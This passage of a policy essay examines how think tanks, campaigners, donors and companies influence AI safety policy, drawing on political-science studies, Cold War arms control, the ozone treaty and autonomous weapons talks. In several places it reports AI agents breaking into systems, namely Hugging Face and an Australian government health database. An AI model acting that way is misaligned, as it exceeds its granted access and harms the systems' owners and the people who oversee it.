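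Critics mostly attacked the finding about ordinary people. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model would underestimate their influence even if it were large, and pointed out that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in 2017 that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Gilens and Page replied that when people get what they want because the rich want it too, that is luck rather than influence.

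Interest groups can also get the policy they want without having influenced the decision. A trade association that backs a popular tax cut, for example, may not have changed a single vote. Gilens and Page could control for public opinion, but not for everything else that makes a proposal both likely to pass and likely to attract lobbying.

There are also two reasons to be careful about applying the result to AI. The groups in the study were mostly large lobbies that *Fortune* had ranked as powerful, very different from small think tanks or university institutes. And the study covered only proposals that pollsters had thought worth asking about, so it offers little evidence about groups that keep an idea alive while few people are interested. It does suggest that the difference between the two kinds of group matters for AI, since AI companies have far better access to ministers than AI campaigners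 do.

### Judging influence in negotiations

International negotiations are too few and too different from one another for that kind of statistical study. In 2001 Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, who studied environmental diplomacy, criticized other researchers for often treating attendance as a sign of influence, since a group could send many people to a summit and hand out leaflets without changing anything. They proposed that a group has influence only if it deliberately passes information to negotiators and the negotiators then act differently than they would have without it.

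Under their method, the researcher first establishes what the group did and whom it could reach. The researcher then looks for effects on the talks, such as whether delegates adopted the group's description of the problem, put its issue on the agenda or changed their positions. Last, the researcher looks for the group's ideas in the final text and tries to trace how they got there, using drafts, interviews and observation. It also helps to ask what would probably have happened if the group had not taken part.

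In *NGO Diplomacy* (2008), Betsill, Corell and their colleagues graded a group's influence as low if it took part without any effect, moderate if it affected the talks but not the agreement, and high if it affected both. Betsill judged environmental groups' influence on the Kyoto Protocol to be moderate. They put pressure on several delegations and wanted rich countries to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, but the protocol set a target of about 5% with a deadline a few years later. Corell rated groups' influence on the desertification talks as high, as the treaty took up their demand for local people to have a say.

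The scale is useful for AI governance because it distinguishes between a group getting what it asked for and causing that outcome. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative got the annual report it wanted from the UN scientific panel, but the UN seems to have reached the idea independently. The organizers of the public consultation for the Paris summit would probably get a low grade for influence on the final statement, since respondents wanted robust regulation and the statement included none.

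Betsill and Corell's method works best where observers can attend negotiations or talk to delegates afterwards, as environmental groups have long been able to do at UN conferences. Nobody outside the two governments can do this for talks between the US and China, where outsiders' influence matters a great deal and the records are secret.

### Recent studies of AI policy

American agencies leave better records, because they often have to ask for public comments and publish what they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and those from universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.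 In these comments, companies therefore did not overwhelm regulators with technical literature, as some critics had feared they would.

But Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to the agencies, not what the agencies did with it. Other research they review is less encouraging for outside groups. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Love's study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, apparently to defend themselves in court, so a citation alone does not show that a think tank influenced a rule.

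Tran and colleagues also left out mass campaigns of near-identical comments because earlier work had found that these have little measurable effect. That finding fits ControlAI's experience with its supporters' emails in Britain.

Other researchers have studied companies' influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they regard as ways for industry to capture regulation, from lobbying to the argument that rules stifle innovation. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news reports are a biased sample because successful private lobbying is rarely reported. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, in *The People Have Spoken*, compared what companies, universities and civil society wanted from the American government's 2025 AI plan, which shows who disagreed with whom but not who prevailed.

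Schiff (2022) found in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, his doctoral work on the early years of American AI policy, that the agenda remained mainly expert-driven. This is encouraging for think tanks, although many of the experts worked for companies or the government. He also found that concern for ethics was partly superficial and tended to give way to innovation and competition with other countries. Roughly the same thing happened to AI safety in 2025.

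### Why did attention return in 2026?

When there is only one case to explain, researchers can use process tracing. They list the rival explanations, work out what evidence each should have left, and look for it. A hoop test, as political scientists call it, checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Failing it rules the explanation out, as when the supposed cause came after the effect. A smoking-gun test checks for evidence so specific that it nearly proves an explanation, such as a think tank's typing errors in a draft law. An explanation that fails this test may still be true, since most influence doesn't leave such obvious traces.

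The return of government attention to AI safety in 2026 has three plausible explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts about timing | What it predicts about content |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and new capabilities | Governments act soon after an alarming event | Their measures address the danger that the event revealed |
| Statements by company leaders | Attention rises after the leaders speak out | Governments take up the leaders' requests, such as a slower pace of development |
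| Earlier work by outside groups | Proposals exist before the events, and some institutions stay active in the quiet period | Official texts repeat unusual details from those proposals |

Incidents and capabilities do well on both counts. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, American officials prepared to raise AI threats from non-state groups with China in May, and the White House arranged early access to new models in June. The US–China incident channel followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Governments also had reason to worry about their own systems. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on 23 September, the day of the Security Council's briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

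Still, incidents can't explain attention that came before them. California and New York both passed their frontier AI laws in 2025. In March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that Democratic state legislators were sharing bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private group called "Frontier AI Legislators". The UN panel's July report had been scheduled since the previous August. Attention had fallen mainly among national leaders, so the change in their attention is what needs explaining.

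Company leaders spoke too late to have started the renewed government attention to AI. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" in September. The White House had acted three months earlier. Altman had also talked about early superintelligence at the New Delhi summit in February, but governments there still signed a declaration that left out frontier risks. The leaders' appeals probably added to the attention in September, when two of the leaders addressed the Security Council. But the American government was hardly following their lead, since it used that meeting to warn against global governance.

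This explanation overlaps with the first, because much of what governments knew about Mythos came from Anthropic. Restricting a model is also a kind of statement by the company, and it is more convincing than a speech because the company loses sales.

Outside groups pass the timing test, but this is weak evidence of influence because almost anyone who had published steadily since 2023 would pass it too. Two UN Security Council meetings at which Yoshua Bengio spoke offer a better comparison. In September 2025 he warned about loss of human control, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to the UN's account, and said that scientists did not know how to guarantee that AI would act safely, as CADE reports. Most members preferred to talk about other things. A year later, after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, he gave a similar warning at a meeting that France had called specifically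 to discuss such risks. The comparison is imperfect because a different country chaired each meeting and Bengio had become co-chair of the UN panel in between, but it suggests that expert warnings were not enough by themselves.

The closest match in content is Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted. It is strong evidence that an outside group got a proposal into Parliament, but not that it changed policy, because the government rejected the bill. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries to agree on international red lines for AI (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Campaigners had used the same phrase in their appeal a year earlier, but it is common in diplomacy, and Türk does not speak for a government. No match as distinctive as the bill has emerged for decisions that governments actually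 took. The US–China incident channel, for instance, resembles a Chinese scholar's proposal, but several other people had proposed one too.

Earlier work by experts probably had more effect on where the renewed attention went. A group of expert advisers had recommended the UN's scientific panel, which was already in place when governments became alarmed. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the panel's creation as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the latest developments would "create more political impetus towards action". But he did not expect them to change much at the UN in the short run, because governments had already decided what form its AI bodies would take.

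Judging by the public record, incidents and new capabilities best explain why and when national leaders started paying attention again. It is much less certain how much outside groups contributed to the resulting decisions. Early drafts of the June executive order would help answer that, as would records of whom its writers met and interviews with the officials who chose the 30-day period for access to new models. If the 30-day figure came from a think tank's paper, that would be better evidence of influence than anything now available. The Trump administration has so far refused to release information about the arrangement.

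## Have outside groups sustained other issues through years of government neglect?

The files behind the American government's AI decisions of 2026 are still closed, but historians can read some of the files on older issues. Nuclear arms control, the ozone layer and autonomous weapons are useful comparisons because outside groups worked on each for years while governments were unwilling to act. Governments eventually signed treaties on nuclear arms and the ozone layer, and outsiders probably affected the timing or content. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have won over most governments but still have no treaty.

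### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat. Everyone on board became ill and one man died. The following year Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto calling for talks between East and West. In 1957 the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash. This was the first of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists met as individuals and took what they learned home to their governments. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

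Leaders' willingness to limit nuclear weapons rose and fell in these years, though "neglect" isn't quite the right word, because they thought about the weapons often. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in 1958 and Dwight Eisenhower joined him five months later. The Soviet Union ended the pause in 1961 by testing again. Meanwhile, talks on a permanent ban had stalled over verification. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

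At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Russian scientists suggested getting round this with "black boxes", sealed seismic stations that would record tremors without foreign staff. In December Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet soil. A fairly specific idea had gone from an unofficial meeting to a head of government in three months.

The black box proposal didn't get into the treaty, however. The two leaders could not agree on how many inspections to allow alongside the boxes, so in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the other's borders, so neither needed black boxes.

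The obvious explanation for the treaty's timing is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both leaders. But the public had also worried about fallout for nearly a decade, partly because scientists such as Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, had disputed official assurances that it was harmless. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of newer research on Pugwash, the historian John Krige points out that even the US State Department's short history of the treaty traces its origins to public attention to fallout. He regrets that historians of Pugwash had not followed this up. The scientists may have contributed more to the treaty by alarming voters than by talking to each other in private.

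The idea of seismic monitoring stations returned in the 1980s, when US-Soviet relations were bad again. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration declined to join him, partly because it doubted that a ban on underground tests could work without better verification. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and in the summer of 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors, an issue officials had argued about since the 1950s. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, though it has never entered into force.

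### How an argument about missile defences reached Moscow

Historians have studied Pugwash's influence most closely in the case of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists began to think that these defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one country built them, the other could cheaply add enough warheads to get through, which would speed up the arms race. The defences would also work better against the few missiles that survived a surprise attack than against a full arsenal, so each side would be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

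The Soviet government was not persuaded. When Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey in June 1967, Kosygin objected that defensive weapons were not the ones causing the arms race. A year later the two governments agreed to hold talks, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and Johnson called them off. Talks opened in November 1969. The treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, and the two governments cut the limit to one in 1974. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

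American scientists had been pressing the argument with their Soviet colleagues since at least January 1964. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was sceptical at first but became more sympathetic later that year after further informal meetings, according to two Americans who met him before and after them. Much of this persuasion took place outside the main conferences, in a smaller group of Americans and Russians that grew out of them. Soviet officials attended one of the group's meetings in December 1967.

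In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these scientists then influenced their leaders. He worked in Moscow archives for the book and was challenging a common view that such activists had made almost no difference. The Soviet scientists were prestigious and had personal connections to Leonid Brezhnev and other top leaders, and Soviet officials did start to use the American argument in negotiations. But very little direct evidence survives of what advice the leaders received, and Soviet negotiators may have used American terms simply because the Americans would understand them.

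*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote that Pugwash proposals had led to six agreements, including the test ban and the missile-defence treaty. Millionshchikov was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group, so he had the same reason to claim success as a campaign group writing to its donors. This weakens the report as an example of the inside evidence that is missing for AI.

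Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives more of the credit to people in the United States. He argues that an American epistemic community, in Haas's sense, developed the theory of arms control, which the American government chose as the basis for negotiations and which then spread to the Soviet Union. The experts belonged to several factions that disagreed about a good deal but had common rivals. This is mildly encouraging for AI researchers, who also disagree. Adler's account also weakens the case for Pugwash's influence, because American officials could have taken the same argument to Moscow themselves, and to some extent they did.

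Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They had caught up with the United States in nuclear forces, the arms race was expensive, and Brezhnev wanted an agreement that would improve relations. Their engineers may also have concluded by then that a working shield was out of reach, in which case they gave up very little by signing. If leaders still believed in the technology, they probably needed some persuading to give it up, which would make the scientists' argument much more important. The surviving evidence doesn't settle what they believed. Pugwash most likely made the argument familiar in Moscow before official talks began, and so made it easier for leaders to accept a limit that already suited them.

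#### Whose scientists were they?

Some historians doubt that Pugwash was an outside group. The Soviet authorities decided which scientists from the Eastern bloc could attend. According to Gordon Barrett's research, which Evangelista and colleagues review, the Chinese Communist Party chose delegates for their politics, told them what to say and questioned them when they got home. China left in 1964, the year it tested its first nuclear bomb, and Barrett regards its participation as a way of hiding the weapons programme. Krige finds this view too hostile because other delegations also served national strategies. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, did not need coaching because he already shared the US government's views.

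These ties limited what delegates could say, but they were also how Pugwash reached governments. A Soviet scientist could agree with the Americans about everything and still have no effect on policy if nobody in the Kremlin trusted him. The same is true of the Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on military AI. Evangelista is cautious about applying the lesson to China. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them unusual access, and he asks whether Chinese leaders do the same. Meetings between American and Chinese experts are also much more common than meetings with Soviet scientists were, so each one is less special.

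### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light and the skin cancers it causes. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

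In the United States, the NRDC petitioned for a ban on CFC sprays within months, many consumers stopped buying them, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in nearly all sprays. Giving them up was easy because other propellants were cheap and some products, such as deodorant, could be sold as sticks instead.

Interest then faded. Many Americans assumed the spray-can ban had solved the problem. In October 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced it was considering limits on the remaining uses, but the Reagan administration took office three months later and did little to advance the plan. The science also seemed less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes.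 Meanwhile, worldwide use of CFCs began to grow again.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a multilateral body, and the NRDC kept the issue alive. In 1982 UNEP began negotiations that led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. In 1984 the NRDC sued the EPA under a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which required the agency to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger people. The NRDC argued that the EPA had in effect admitted the danger in its 1980 announcement and so had to act. The EPA settled, and agreed to decide by 1987 whether to regulate further.

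In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". It made the problem famous, but its effect on the treaty is disputed. Researchers did not establish that chlorine from CFCs was the cause until the autumn of 1987, too late for the negotiators to rely on that finding. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintained that the hole had not influenced the talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that it had, because it made people far more willing to act before they had proof. It seems unlikely that delegates ignored it entirely.

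Industry changed its position in September 1986, when an alliance of American producers and users of CFCs announced it would support international limits. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies had already lost the spray-can business while their European competitors kept theirs. The EPA was now working to a deadline, so American companies could face more rules that applied only to them, whereas an international agreement would also bind their competitors.

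European producers suspected that DuPont simply wanted to sell the new chemicals. They may have been partly right, but DuPont had neglected these chemicals for years when it saw no regulation coming, so the profit motive alone doesn't explain the change.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. It restricted trade with countries that did not join, so producers could not avoid the limits by moving there. It also provided for regular scientific reviews. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the gases by 2000.

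The NRDC filed its lawsuit before the world knew about the ozone hole, so the hole can't explain the suit. Many claims of influence fail this kind of test. Outsiders can also trace how the suit worked. A legal deadline made American rules more likely, which gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. But the suit doesn't explain well why France or Japan signed. It also depended on some luck, because Congress had written the duty into law in 1977, when the issue was popular.

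### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began pressing for a treaty against them in April 2013. In 2014 governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

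Government attention to autonomous weapons never collapsed as it did with CFCs. It stayed low, at a few weeks of meetings a year. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, but two years later they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners spent the time persuading more governments, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution on the weapons by 166 votes to 3. Groups also prepared material for negotiators. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

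The war in Ukraine made the subject more urgent from 2022, because both armies used large numbers of drones and jamming gave them a reason to build drones that could work without an operator. But the war also gave Russia a strong reason to refuse any limits.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. The convention's members met in Geneva that November for their five-yearly review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

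The proposal grew weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the changes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty:

1. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, which cost time.
2. By Thursday evening the main passages were in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for disputed text. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
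3. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody could quite explain. Supporters of a treaty later gave it up and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about two on Saturday morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

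By the end of 2026, the talks had produced a mandate for an expert group to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", Jurist reports, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, thought the outcome could be seen either positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

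The half-full view has some merit, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But Russia and the United States can each still block the result. The campaigners had done most of what Kingdon's model recommends. They had a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will in most of the world, but that wasn't enough without the support of the countries that build the weapons.

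They could now try to write a treaty outside the convention, as governments and campaigners did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Any willing country could join those treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Such treaties can still make a weapon disreputable, but members may leave when they feel threatened. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have all left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they fear Russia.

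### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Four conditions help to explain why governments limited CFCs and some nuclear activities but not autonomous weapons.

| Condition | Nuclear tests and missile defences | CFCs | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Yes for fallout; only a theory for missile defences | Not until 1985, then yes | Partly, since it is hard to prove that a machine chose the target | Partly: incidents, but not the worst outcomes |
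| Few producers | Yes, a handful of states | Yes, roughly twenty companies | No, as cheap drones spread | Yes at the frontier, less so just behind it |
| Acceptable substitutes | Yes, underground tests and more missiles | Yes, within a few years | Partly: remote control, which jamming can defeat | No for the systems, partly for how companies release them |
| Verification | Yes, from a distance | Yes, from production and trade figures | Very hard | Partly: large data centres are visible, but not what runs in them |

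Measurable harm seems to help a great deal in sustaining an issue, but it doesn't seem essential. Anyone could follow the ozone hole from one October to the next. Frontier AI has no comparable measure, because officials can't judge how close a serious loss of control might be from a count of incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The missile-defence treaty is a more hopeful precedent, since it rested on an argument about a war that had not happened. However, both governments already took the threat of that war seriously, and many governments don't yet take the risk from AI that seriously.

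The condition that most favours AI regulation is that only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable systems. One government could therefore regulate much of the industry, as it could with CFCs. But the US government, which led the efforts on ozone, now rejects global governance of AI. American campaigners also lack the legal tool the NRDC had, because no federal law obliges an agency to regulate frontier AI once it recognises a danger. State laws could supply some of the same pressure. A company that has to satisfy California, New York and Illinois separately may come to prefer a single national rule, much as DuPont's industry came to prefer a treaty. But it may equally prefer a national rule that cancels the state laws and requires little else, of the kind companies' allies in Congress tried to pass in 2025.

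AI's biggest disadvantage compared with these issues is its lack of substitutes. In every successful case, governments gave up something they could manage without. They moved nuclear tests underground, did without missile shields that may never have worked, and switched refrigerators to another gas. A country that forgoes a more capable AI system has no equivalent to buy, and it may fear that a rival will build the system instead. This is a serious obstacle to a ban on superintelligence, but a much smaller one to rules on testing or reporting incidents, which let companies go on selling almost everything they sell now.

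AI is harder to verify than CFCs but easier than autonomous weapons. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips and satellites can find the buildings. But the same building can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy in secret. Test-ban negotiators had a similar problem with underground explosions, which they couldn't reliably tell from earthquakes. They left those tests out of the 1963 treaty, and seismologists spent the next three decades learning to tell the difference.

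## Who pays for this work, and whom does it represent?

Seismologists could spend three decades on that problem largely because the American government wanted to detect Soviet tests and paid for much of their research. AI safety groups couldn't count on that kind of support in 2025, and kept going because private donors gave them more money than the year before. A group with private money can carry on when a minister loses interest, but it depends on donors whom nobody elected, and increasingly on people who got rich from AI.

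### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its support doubled in 2025, the same year the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

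*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) estimated that American private foundations gave a little over $300 million to AI programmes of all kinds from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The comparison is rough because the estimate relies on a public directory that may miss some grants.

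The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much each of the main funders gives to AI safety:

| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Rich donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
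| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is about $50 million above Coefficient's own, and its 2026 figure for Longview doubles the grants from the first half of the year. The bulletin also lists five smaller funders, none of which gives more than about $20 million a year. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, and the three largest funders together account for about nine-tenths.

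Funding decisions are even more concentrated than the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, but most of it has to pass through "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety.

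This arrangement suits groups that want to outlast a period of government neglect. Epoch AI, which reviewed the evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model, has $68 million from Coefficient for three years, so it can hire people whatever the theme of the next summit. But a group that Coefficient turns down has few other sources of money. Coefficient also tries to start organisations that it thinks ought to exist, so its staff's views affect which policy ideas anyone works on.

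### Money that depends on AI companies

Much of the new money for AI safety comes from the industry that safety groups are supposed to watch. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). In October 2026, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund with 5% of its own shares, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

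Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It hasn't said that the money will go to AI safety, and has mentioned work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. The founders' and employees' own donations are more likely to reach safety groups, since several of them have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good.

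Outside scrutiny of AI companies already depends partly on this kind of wealth. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, as Anthropic since has. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny.

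Several of the donors who hold shares in AI companies want strict rules. But a safety group may hesitate to recommend a long pause in AI development if the pause would wipe out its main donor's fortune.

The more practical worry is that AI companies could crash in value, leaving donors with less to give. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person thought the chance was somewhat above 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of money in AI too, so a crash would also leave these older donors with less to give. Another person replied that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

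That reply is reasonable for groups preparing for superintelligence within a few years, but less so for those that monitor models already in use. A crash would probably also make governments lose interest in AI safety, so groups could lose their donors and their audience at the same time. The groups survived the quiet period of 2025 during a boom, and nobody knows how they would manage in a slump.

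### Company money in think tanks

Brookings states in its AI commentaries that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give it general, unrestricted donations, and that donations do not influence its findings. "Unrestricted" means that the companies don't choose which projects their money supports. This gives them less control than commissioning a report would, but the money helps fund the whole institution, so no researcher there is entirely independent of it.

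Any effect of funding on what Brookings publishes is hard to detect. Its 2025 commentary against a single world regulator for AI might please a company that dislikes regulation, but OpenAI's leaders had called for such a body. Funding could also keep some papers from being written, and readers would have no way of noticing.

A company can benefit from research without changing the researchers' conclusions, by paying for work on questions whose likely answers suit it. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which looks for ways to make different countries' AI rules and standards fit together. The report discloses the funding and declares no conflicts of interest. Two Microsoft employees sat on its advisory group. Compatible rules may well be a good idea, but they would also save Google money.

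*The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (Le Goff, 2025) goes further and says that European think tanks are open to capture by industry and that this makes them favour soft regulation. Le Goff gives no data for this, and think tanks that favour soft regulation may instead attract companies that already agree with them.

### Advisers in Washington and London

In October 2023 the news site Politico accused Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) of building a network of AI advisers in Washington. Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was getting lawmakers to focus on remote catastrophes and on licensing rules that would favour established companies, some of which had ties to Open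 Philanthropy. A month earlier Politico had reported that people linked to effective altruism were shaping Rishi Sunak's plans for AI in London.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon said that it did not run the programme to promote particular policies and that its fellows held a range of views. The offices that took the fellows could also have refused them or ignored their advice. But a congressional office with a small budget will often accept a free expert, and the donor has a large say in which kinds of expert are offered free.

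Companies have used the same method. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and others were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Events since then suggest that such advisers have limited power. Both governments gave AI safety less prominence in 2025, although people from these networks had worked in and around them for two years. They may have had more effect on the details of policy, which politicians often leave to their staff. Politicians now also use the charge as an attack. Olson describes how the Trump White House has sharply criticized effective altruism, so a safety group with this kind of funding may find it harder to get a hearing from Republicans.

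### Spending on the 2026 elections

American super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million in August 2025 and supported light regulation, with national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

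Public First wanted stronger safeguards, but it also took industry money. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost even though the pro-regulation side spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't gain much from the result.

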